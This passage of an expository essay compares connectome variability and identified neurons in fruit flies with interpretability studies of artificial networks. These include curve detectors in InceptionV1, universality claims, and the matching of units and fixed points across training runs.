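Some of this disagreement comes from the maps rather than from differences between the flies' brains. The software that detects synapses misses some and marks others that don't exist. A larger problem is that a synapse enters the connectome only if someone has reconstructed the neurons on both sides of it. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2023) reports that in FlyWire, 92% of the sending sides were attached to neurons but only 44% of the receiving sides were. Most of the rest lie on fine twigs that nobody has joined to a cell.

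A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a connection has $N$ real synapses and each has a chance $p$ of entering the map, the recorded number has the mean and standard deviation

$$\text{mean} = Np, \qquad \text{s.d.} = \sqrt{Np(1-p)}$$

With 68 real synapses and $p = 0.44$, the map would show about 30, give or take 4. For identical connections on the two sides of the brain, the mapped counts would often differ by five or six synapses. A connection with two real synapses would have a $0.56^2$, or about 31%, chance of being missed entirely. Weak connections would therefore appear in the maps of some hemispheres and not others, even if every hemisphere had the same ones. The calculation probably understates the noise, because losing a twig removes all its synapses from the map at once.

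Schlegel and colleagues did this more carefully for the two halves of FlyWire.

1. They scaled up the recorded synapse numbers, using the share of synapses attached in each brain region, to get an imaginary complete brain.

2. They drew a random sample of its synapses at the same rate, then added and deleted synapses at the known error rates of the detection software.

3. They repeated the sampling many times, which gave a range of numbers that measurement alone could produce for each connection.

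4. They checked whether the real difference between left and right fell inside that range.

Technical noise could account for about 65% of the differences in synapse count between the two sides, and for nearly all of them in the weakest connections. For example, a connection with 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right needs no biological explanation. The team advises against treating differences of 30% or less as meaningful. Larger ones probably reflect biology, so the result gives a lower bound on biological variation between the two sides. The analysis doesn't separate noise from biological variation in the differences between the two flies, because their connectomes were made with different microscopes and software.

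Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that one fly's wiring diagram should be useful for studying any normal individual, although males and females differ and the mushroom body is unusually variable. Researchers already rely on this similarity between individuals to trace signals from the brain to the legs. The FlyWire connectome ends at the neck, where 1,303 neurons run down to the nerve cord and 2,364 run up from it. To trace signals past the neck, researchers matched these neurons with their counterparts in connectomes of two other flies' nerve cords, one of them from a male. The resulting picture of the whole nervous system is schematic and comes from several animals, as the worm's did in 1986.

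### Predicting other flies from one connectome

If strong connections recur, a model built from one fly should predict what happens in others. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 FlyWire neurons, all with the same simple electrical behaviour:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - \left(v_i - V_{\text{rest}}\right)}{T}$$

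Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, $T$ sets how quickly it returns there, and $g_i$ is the input from other neurons. Whenever neuron $j$ spikes, $g_i$ jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from $j$ to $i$, up if $j$ excites $i$ and down if $j$ inhibits it, and then fades within milliseconds. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts spikes and resets. The team could adjust only the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The other numbers came from the connectome, from predictions of each neuron's transmitter, and from earlier measurements and models.

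The main test of the model was feeding. A hungry fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

The team compared the model with living flies, using strains in which a genetic switch makes one cell type sensitive to light. They found 106 of these cell types in FlyWire. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would make MN9 fire, and 10 of the 11 did make real flies lift the proboscis. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 had an effect. These experiments rely on cell types both to find the labelled cells in the connectome and to treat ten flies of one strain as repeats of the same test.

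Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most cell types in the light experiment had no effect, and guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106. Without that experiment the rate is 84%. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had linked one group of taste neurons, known as Ir94e neurons, to an attraction to low salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress the proboscis response. In living flies they did suppress it, except when the sugar was very strong, which the model had also predicted. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons have 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell. The model predicted that only the first group would drive that cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

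The model's failures also follow a pattern. All its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting one of them changes nothing. The model therefore missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed the effect of Usnea, a type that seems to need neuropeptides, the kind of signal that wiring diagrams failed to capture in the worm. Simulations of the worm's wiring did much worse, but Randi and colleagues tested them against the size of the response in every measurable pair of neurons. This was more demanding than the test used by Shiu and colleagues, who mostly asked whether a given neuron would fire or a movement would occur.

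### Wiring plus a task

Even in the fly, wiring isn't enough to explain some properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types that help the fly see motion. They merged two partial reconstructions from different flies and assumed that the columns of the visual system, which correspond to the facets of the eye, all have the same wiring. Repeating the pattern over 721 columns gave a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

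Because cells of one type share their properties in this model, it has only 734 unknown numbers, such as the strength of a single synapse between two given types. The team set them by training the model to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies. They did this 50 times and compared the ten best-performing models with results from 26 experimental studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening light, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and that T5 cells detect moving dark edges.

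When the team kept the full wiring but gave the unknown numbers random values, the model still got brightening and darkening right but did badly on the direction of motion. Training helped, but the trained models didn't always work the way the fly does. The neuron T4c responds to upward motion in real flies, and it did so in some of the 50 models. In others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The three groups performed the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. In the downward group, two of the inhibitory inputs to T4c had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening.

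This is degeneracy, as in the crab models, but with the wiring held fixed. A single recording from T4c in any fly is enough to rule out the wrong groups, but only because T4c behaves the same way in other flies. Treating the four subtypes of T4 as one type, and those of T5 as another, did not harm the predictions, but treating all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another ruined them.

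Researchers no longer have to piece this wiring together. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Lösche and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the neurons of a whole visual system from one connectome. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses wiring alone, without simulation-based training, to predict that six cell types help the fly see shapes. Recordings are needed to test this prediction.

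### Random inputs to the mushroom body

All these predictions concern circuits in which a given type of cell has much the same partners in every fly, but the mushroom body is different. A smell first activates receptor neurons on the antennae. Neurons with the same receptor send their axons to the same glomerulus, one of about 50 small balls of synapses. Projection neurons then carry the signal from each glomerulus to the lateral horn, which researchers think handles innate reactions to smells, and to the mushroom body. There, the projection neurons connect with about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. The Kenyon cells connect with a much smaller set of output neurons that influence what the fly does.

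In 2013 Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells back to their glomeruli. Each cell received input from a different and apparently random combination of glomeruli. The combinations had no visible relation to the smells that the glomeruli respond to, or to the shape or developmental origin of the Kenyon cells. A researcher who records from a Kenyon cell in one fly therefore has no corresponding cell to look for in another fly.

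In a larger survey, *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) mapped these connections in a whole-brain electron microscope volume. They found that inputs responding to food smells converge on certain classes of Kenyon cell more often than expected by chance, and traced this to the places where the fibres of particular cell types overlap. According to Ganguly, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body*, Kenyon cells with visual input also sample at random, but from a small, fixed set of inputs. The wiring is therefore random only within limits. These limits change the odds of a connection but don't determine which Kenyon cell will have it, so Kenyon cells are still not identified neurons.

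### Storing a smell in random wiring

Random wiring can be useful for memory, because it spreads similar smells over different cells. Suppose that a Kenyon cell receives input from six randomly chosen glomeruli and fires only if at least four of them are active, and that smell A activates 30% of all glomeruli. The probability that the cell fires is

$$P = \sum_{k=4}^{6} \binom{6}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{\,6-k} \approx 0.07$$

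About 140 of 2,000 Kenyon cells would respond. Suppose a smell B also activates 30% of the glomeruli, half of them the same as for A. The same kind of counting gives a probability of about 0.013 that a cell fires for both smells. Only about 27 of the 140 cells for A, less than a fifth, would therefore also respond to B, even though the smells share half of their glomeruli. In the real fly, a single large neuron called APL also inhibits the Kenyon cells and helps to regulate how many fire.

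Learning then changes the connections from the active Kenyon cells to the output neurons. Suppose one output neuron receives a synapse of strength 1 from every Kenyon cell, so that A and B each produce an input of 140. When the fly meets A together with something unpleasant, the synapses from the 140 active cells fall to half their strength. Smell A now produces an input of 70, while B still produces about 127. The fly can then respond differently to A, while its response to B hardly changes.

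This explanation relies on statistics of the wiring, namely the number of Kenyon cells, the number of inputs to each, the threshold and the rule for changing synapses. It does not refer to any particular Kenyon cell. If all the connections from the glomeruli were redrawn at random, a different set of about 140 cells would respond to A, but the overlap with B would be about the same, and learning would still change the synapses of whichever cells had fired. In the worm's touch circuit, by contrast, particular cells matter, since exchanging the connections of two of its interneurons would make the animal move the wrong way.

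Experiments support the idea that flies can learn almost any pattern of projection neuron activity. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) artificially activated arbitrary sets of projection neurons and found that flies could learn the resulting patterns as they would learn a smell.

Surprisingly, output neurons respond to a smell in much the same way in different flies. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) attributes this similarity to the many Kenyon cells that converge on each output neuron, and finds that it does not require learning. In the example above, the individual cells have no counterparts in other flies, but random wiring makes the number that respond to A vary from fly to fly with a standard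 deviation of only about 11, or 8% of the total.

Caron's result leaves open how similar Kenyon cell activity is from fly to fly. Recordings published in 2023 showed that the mushroom body represents smells with a structure that is the same across flies. Even random wiring would produce some of this structure, because smells that activate some of the same glomeruli will activate some of the same Kenyon cells in any fly. The wiring biases that Zheng and colleagues found could add to it.

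Researchers can also identify each glomerulus and its projection neurons at one end of the circuit, and the individual output neurons at the other, in every fly. They needed to do this to discover that the middle layer is random, because comparing the inputs of different Kenyon cells requires knowing which glomerulus each input comes from.

### A third more Kenyon cells

The two connectomes happen to differ enough in their number of Kenyon cells to test how much that number matters. FlyWire has 2,597 Kenyon cells on the right and 2,580 on the left, while the hemibrain has 1,917. Schlegel and colleagues put the difference at 30%, far above the average of 5% for groups of neurons. One type, KCg-m, is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire. Both sides of the FlyWire brain have the extra cells, so the cause affected the whole animal. One possible cause is poor food, because a lack of protein in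 the larva's diet can raise the number of KCg-m cells.

KCg-m cells are more numerous in the two FlyWire hemispheres than in the hemibrain, but their combined share of the wiring hardly differs. They receive about 55% of the projection neurons' output to Kenyon cells in all three hemispheres, and they contribute similar amounts of input to the output neurons. Each cell has fewer partners in FlyWire, where it receives input from an average of 5.7 or 5.9 types of projection neuron in the two hemispheres, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain. Inhibition from APL is also spread over more cells, so the balance between excitation and inhibition in each cell stays about the same.

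The team used an existing model to calculate how many inputs per cell would best separate smells, and the best number was lower for the brain with more KCg-m cells. They see this as evidence that the brain compensates for the extra cells, which is plausible but based on two flies. In earlier experiments, however, researchers genetically raised the number of Kenyon cells and saw a modest increase in the inputs to each cell. The team suggests that the timing of the change or the types of Kenyon cell affected could explain the conflict.

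### Wiring that differs between individuals

Flies can learn a smell with any of these random arrangements, so the differences between them may have little effect on behaviour. Differences in wiring elsewhere in the brain do affect it. In 2020 Linneweber and colleagues reported that flies with more asymmetric wiring in a group of visual neurons, the dorsal cluster neurons, kept a better course when walking freely towards a visual object. Flies do not inherit the degree of asymmetry, which arises by chance as the brain develops.

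The researchers then tested whether the wiring was the cause. Silencing the dorsal cluster neurons removed the relation between anatomy and behaviour, and making the wiring more asymmetric improved a fly's response to the object. To predict how well a particular fly holds its course, the researchers had to find the same group of neurons in that fly's own brain and look at how it was wired. A connectome of another fly could show only that these neurons exist and roughly where they connect.

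A single connectome may also record an uncommon wiring pattern. *Drosophila* has a pair of small structures near the middle of the brain called the asymmetrical bodies. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* reports that one group of neurons sends its axons only to the right asymmetrical body in about 95% of normal flies, and to both in the remaining 5%. A team that mapped one fly would have about a one in twenty chance of recording the rarer arrangement, and could not tell from that map alone that it was rare.

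## Curve detectors in image-recognition networks

Researchers who explain circuits in artificial networks often study a single trained network, as a team might map the wiring of a single fly's brain. One of the best-studied examples is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. It assigns a photograph to one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues at OpenAI spent months studying ten of its units that respond to curved lines.

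InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each unit has copies with the same weights at many positions across the image. Researchers count the copies as one unit and name it by its layer and number, so 3b:379 is unit 379 in the layer called mixed3b. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah estimates that this sharing often cuts the number of distinct units in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. On a generous definition, InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units for early vision, few enough for a small team to look at them all, whereas the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons.

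### Evidence from pictures

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven arguments that the units detect curves, several of them modelled on experiments in visual neuroscience. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives the details, in many cases only for unit 3b:379.

One method, feature visualization, starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make a unit fire as strongly as possible. Features appear in the final picture because they raised the unit's activation. For the curve units, the result was always a curve, even when the team also optimized for variety among the pictures. But the pictures that activate a unit most strongly may not be typical of what it responds to in ordinary photographs.

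Cammarata sorted more than 800 ImageNet images by hand, without seeing how strongly unit 3b:379 had responded to them. He used four groups: curves in the unit's preferred orientation, curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation, imperfect curves, and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and curves in the preferred orientation activated the unit most strongly.

The weak responses are harder to interpret. The unit fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that produced weak responses. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size. If 1 image in 100 gives an activation of 500 and 10 in 100 give 20, the single strong response supplies 5 of the 7 points of average activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's activation. The team attributes much of the remainder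 to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualized which earlier units had made 3b:379 fire, faint curves appeared in many of the "unrelated" images. Their explanation is plausible, although a visualization built from the activity of early curve detectors will tend to contain curves.

Drawings let the team choose the orientation and radius of each curve. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in had little effect. They also responded to sharp angles if one side lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

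To test how curve units respond to orientation, the team rotated photographs that excited one of them. As that unit stopped firing, the next one in the family started. Together, the ten units covered the circle except for two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units in the same layer, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill the gaps.

### Reading the weights

Everything so far could in principle have come from an animal experiment. But in a network, researchers can also read the exact strength of every connection. Ignoring one intermediate step in this part of InceptionV1, the activation of curve unit $j$ at position $p$ is

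$$a_j(p) = \max\left(0,\ b_j + \sum_i \sum_d w_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)\right)$$

where $i$ runs over the units of the previous layer, $d$ runs over a 5-by-5 grid of neighbouring positions, and $b_j$ is the bias. Each pair of units is therefore linked by a small square table of 25 weights.

The previous layer has simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are positive along the shape of the curve and zero or slightly negative around it. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. So the later unit's activation increases when early detectors at points along the curve respond to pieces that bend the right way.

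A toy curve detector takes input from three positions along an arch. At each position, an early detector for arches has weight 1 and an early detector for the opposite shape has weight −1, and the bias is −1. A complete arch gives 3 − 1 = 2. An arch with one piece missing gives 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the weak response to imperfect curves. If one piece bends the wrong way, the sum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A complete curve of the opposite shape gives −3 − 1 = −4, so the unit does not activate.

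The tables for the ten units are roughly rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands one unit can predict much of the wiring of the other nine. The explanation therefore relied on repeated wiring, but the repetition was within one network.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by building curve detectors. They set about 50,000 weights by hand, following the scheme they had read from InceptionV1, in which edge detectors feed line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the final curve units. The handmade units' responses to drawn curves approximated those of InceptionV1's units across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade units handled changes in colour and texture less well.

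This is good evidence that the scheme is enough to produce the basic response. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses nothing else, since *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand. The crab models had the same limitation, but here researchers can partly overcome it by comparing the handmade weights with the learned ones.

### The same network in every laboratory

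None of these experiments required a second network, whereas a neurobiologist extending a finding about R15 usually needs another slug. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah lists six advantages of studying artificial networks, including that everyone can study the same network. Google's trained weights are stored in a file, and every copy has the same units in the same order. Olah and his collaborators all know 4c:447 as a car detector. He writes that when a colleague elsewhere posted an image of a network online, he could recognise by eye which neurons the colleague had used.

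Unit numbers don't correspond across training runs, but within one fixed model file each number identifies exactly one unit. There, the number is more reliable than a slug neuron's name, because researchers don't have to identify the unit by its shape or activity and can't mistake it for its neighbour.

OpenAI made this way of working easier with Microscope, a public collection of visualizations of every significant layer and unit in eight vision networks, which it calls "model organisms". As an example of an observation researchers can share, OpenAI says that unit 4c:447 detects cars and draws on a wheel detector, 4b:373. Another researcher can look up both units and check the weights between them.

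Findings about the curve units have accumulated across studies of the same network. A 2021 study found that the units are concentrated in one branch of their layer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the same units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Some items closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at orientations where no single unit did. The study used the drawn curves and plots from the earlier work, so it could show directly which of the known gaps each new item filled. With a newly trained network, it would first have had to find the gaps.

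Researchers can find a unit again by its number and still disagree about what it does, because it may not have one clear role. Unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The car detector in mixed4c also passes its information to units in the next layer that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features than it has units.

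Olah's advantage therefore serves one of the two purposes that repeated wiring served for neurobiologists. It lets any number of people combine experiments on one circuit, even if the wiring differs between training runs. But it gives no reason to expect a curve circuit in another network, so all this work could have described the peculiarities of one network, much as the worm's wiring diagram preserved those of N2U.

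### The universality claim

Universality is the last of three claims about neural networks that Olah and colleagues make in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The claim covers networks with different architectures and training data, so it is broader than saying that two runs with different seeds will agree.

They call all three claims speculative and compare them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They say they have only anecdotal evidence for universality. They had seen a couple of low-level features in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, whose layers are arranged quite differently. The features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene pictures, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

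The features were curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their patch of the image and smooth areas on the other, which may help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They are perhaps the more persuasive example because the team hadn't expected them, whereas a researcher who looks for curve detectors in a new network may accept a doubtful one.

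The curve units respond a little more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues have no agreed explanation for this "combing", but they saw it in many models, including ones trained on Places365. Its recurrence is informative because combing is not part of what makes a unit a curve detector, so the way the team chose the units does not explain it.

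Evidence from animals also offers some support. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* examined single units in an image classifier as a physiologist would neurons. Many were selective for the curvature of an object's boundary wherever it appeared, and their selectivity approached that of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system.

Olah and colleagues write that stronger evidence would require researchers to characterise several features closely and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often fire together without being the same feature. Researchers would then have to show that the weights between matching features have the same structure in each model.

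Olah and colleagues imagined that, if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue a "periodic table of visual features" found across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models of special importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. In an intermediate case, some lessons might carry over between models while others had to be learned again. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was probably true, but said that research on circuits would not be completely doomed if it were false.

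In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah made a stronger claim, describing models as "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together". The evidence in *Zoom In* supports only the recurrence of families of units, which are closer to a fly's cell types than to identified neurons. Suppose one network had ten curve detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, and another had the same set rotated by 18 degrees. Both would cover every orientation and count as evidence for universality. Yet each unit in one network would lie halfway between two units in the other, so none would have a true counterpart.

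### Matching units across training runs

Researchers had tried to match individual units across networks several years before *Zoom In*. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired units one-to-one between networks to maximize the total correlation of their activations. Some units had close partners in the other networks, but others had none.

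A unit with no partner in another network might still have its information spread over several units there. The team therefore also tried to predict each unit's activation from a small number of units in another network, which worked for some of the units that one-to-one matching had missed. They concluded that small groups of units often represent the same set of properties in different runs, but divide those properties differently among the individual units. On this evidence, some units in early image classifiers are comparable to identified neurons, but many are not.

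In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Johannes Mehrer and colleagues compared whole layers of networks that again differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they measured how much the activations differed between every pair of test images, then compared these measurements across networks. The networks classified images about equally well, but their intermediate and later layers differed substantially. Most of the differences were in how the networks arranged individual images within a category, rather than in how they arranged the categories relative to one another. Mehrer and colleagues advised neuroscientists who use such networks as models of the brain to base their conclusions on several training runs.

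### Similar geometry, different units

Comparing tables of differences avoids the problem of matching, because the tables do not refer to any particular unit. Two networks can therefore have identical tables without sharing any units. In the made-up example below, each of two runs has two units, and the numbers are their activations for four images.

| Image | Run 1, unit 1 | Run 1, unit 2 | Run 2, unit 1 | Run 2, unit 2 |
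|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither curve nor fur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Curve only | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Fur only | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Curve and fur | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

In run 1, one unit detects curves and the other detects fur. In run 2, the first unit responds to either, and the second responds to fur but is inhibited by curves. The distance between two images, treating the two activations as coordinates, is nevertheless the same in both runs. For the first two images it is 2 in run 1, and in run 2 it is

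$$\sqrt{(1.41 - 0)^2 + (0 - 1.41)^2} \approx 2$$

The same is true of the other five pairs, because run 2 is run 1 turned by 45 degrees and shifted, and turning or shifting points never changes the distances between them. But the best correlation between a unit in one run and a unit in the other is only about 0.71.

Run 2 represents curves as a direction rather than a single unit. Subtracting its second activation from its first gives about −1.41 for both images without a curve and 1.41 for both images with one. The two runs therefore share a feature, as *Zoom In* uses the word, but not a unit. Switching off the first unit in run 2 to remove only the network's response to curves would also disturb its response to fur.

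The distinction matters for later work on whether networks become more alike as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training data and training goals. They tested whether the images most similar to a given image in one model were also the most similar in another. Models that did well on a wider range of visual tasks matched one another more closely than weaker models did. The paper proposes that representations converge as models grow larger and more capable.

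Their measure depends only on which images lie close together, so the two runs in the table would score perfectly. A researcher applying what is known about 3b:379 to a newly trained network could take such convergence as a reason to expect that the network represents curves somewhere. The researcher would still have to find the unit or direction that represents them and check whether its weights implement the same circuit.

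## Small networks trained many times on one task

Image classifiers are hard to compare across training runs because nobody knows everything such a network computes. If a unit in one network has no match in another, the second network may lack that unit's function or carry it out differently. Small tasks remove much of this uncertainty. When the task is to add two numbers, researchers know every correct answer, can test the network on every input, and can sometimes work out its whole algorithm. They can then train the network again from another seed and compare the two algorithms.

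### Recurrent networks and their fixed points

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of networks on three simple tasks. A recurrent network handles its input one step at a time. At each step it calculates a new list of activations, its state, from the previous state and the current input:

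$$h_t = F(h_{t-1},\ x_t)$$

In the first task, the network received three channels with occasional pulses of +1 or −1 and had to report the last pulse on each channel. In the second, it had to produce a wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. In the third, it had to keep a running total of one noisy signal while ignoring another. The team combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 configurations with 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task.

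The first of two comparisons measured the geometry of the networks' activity, meaning how well a linear transformation such as turning or stretching could line up one network's states with another's. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function in all three tasks. In the running-total task, some trained networks scored as more similar to untrained networks than to trained ones with a different activation function. The measure was therefore a poor guide to whether two networks computed the same thing.

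The other comparison used fixed points. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. A single unit is enough to show how fixed points can store a memory:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Without input, this unit has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. From a state of 0.1 it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at 0.96. The outer two points are stable, but the one at 0 is unstable because any small push sends the state away from it. An input of −3 takes the state from 0.96 to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. The unit therefore stores the sign of the last large pulse.

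The three-channel task has eight possible combinations to remember, and a typical network had eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable points between them steered the state towards one of the corners. The team started each network 100 times near each fixed point and charted where the state went. These charts were very similar across architectures, even though the geometry differed.

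The team matched fixed points between networks by the output each network gave at each point, much as crab researchers identify a neuron by the muscle it drives. The method requires both networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the team discarded networks with an unusual number, fewer than 10% of the population. Discarding them makes the agreement between networks look slightly better than it was. Some of the agreement also follows from the task, since any network that holds eight memories without input needs about eight states that persist. The unstable points and the routes between them are better evidence, because the task doesn't determine them so directly.

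The other tasks gave similar but less tidy results. In the wave task, each input frequency had one fixed point, and the state circled around it. In the running-total task, the fixed points lay roughly along a line, and the state moved along the line as the total changed. The arrangement of these points varied with the activation function. The simplest architecture kept the total in one dimension, while the others spread it over many.

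### Adding on a circle

Fixed points describe how a network's state moves, but not how its weights produce the movement. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out both for a small transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. Transformers treat the input as a series of items, and components called attention heads carry information from one item to another.

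The task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answer for all of these but did badly on the rest. It began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

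The finished network adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ as follows.

1. It places the numbers on a circle. For a given frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.

2. It combines these values into the cosine and sine of the angle for $a + b$, using identities from school trigonometry such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

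Here $x$ and $y$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$. Going once round the circle changes nothing, so 126 and 13 have the same angle and the network doesn't need to calculate the remainder separately.

3. It gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

This network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the 512 units in its hidden layer, a single frequency almost entirely explained the unit's activations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the error sharply, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%.

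A smaller case shows why the choice of frequency matters. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer is 1, and the score of each candidate answer $c$ is $\cos(2\pi k(8-c)/7)$.

| Answer $c$ | Score for $k=1$ | Score for $k=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
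| 6 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

Both frequencies give 1 the highest score, but the runners-up are 0 and 2 for $k=1$ and 3 and 6 for $k=3$. Adding the scores widens the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, which is why a network benefits from using several frequencies. If one run used only $k=1$ and another only $k=3$, they would use the same method but have no components in common, so deleting frequency 1 would ruin the first network without affecting the second.

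### Five runs, five sets of frequencies

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. All four networks used the same method, with these frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Of the ten pairs of runs, three share one frequency and seven share none. Drawing the frequencies at random from the 56 would produce about 2.8 matches on average, so there is no sign that any frequency is favoured.

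Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a nonzero constant only relabels them, and the right relabelling turns a circuit for frequency 1 into a circuit for any other frequency. The frequencies are therefore equally good, and small accidents in training can determine which ones a network uses.

A frequency is still a better name than a unit number, because frequency 42 means the same thing in every run. But a frequency is only partly like an identified neuron, because many units share one (44 units in the main network had frequency 14) and most runs lack any given frequency. It is more like a cell type that appears in some animals and not in others.

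The differences also affect how researchers study training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage if it used only its final frequencies. This measure improved before the network's answers to new questions did, so the circuit had formed gradually before grokking became visible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated such measures. But the measure depends on the finished mechanism, and one run's frequencies would be useless for tracking another, so Nanda and colleagues had to find each run's frequencies first. They also tried a version that doesn't require knowing the final frequencies in advance, which tests all 56 frequencies and takes the one whose removal does the most harm.

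### Strong and weak universality

Networks trained on modular addition can easily differ from run to run, because the alternatives available to them are interchangeable. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a family of tasks in which some alternatives are simpler or more useful than others. They also split the universality claim, which Olah and colleagues had made about image classifiers, into two. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

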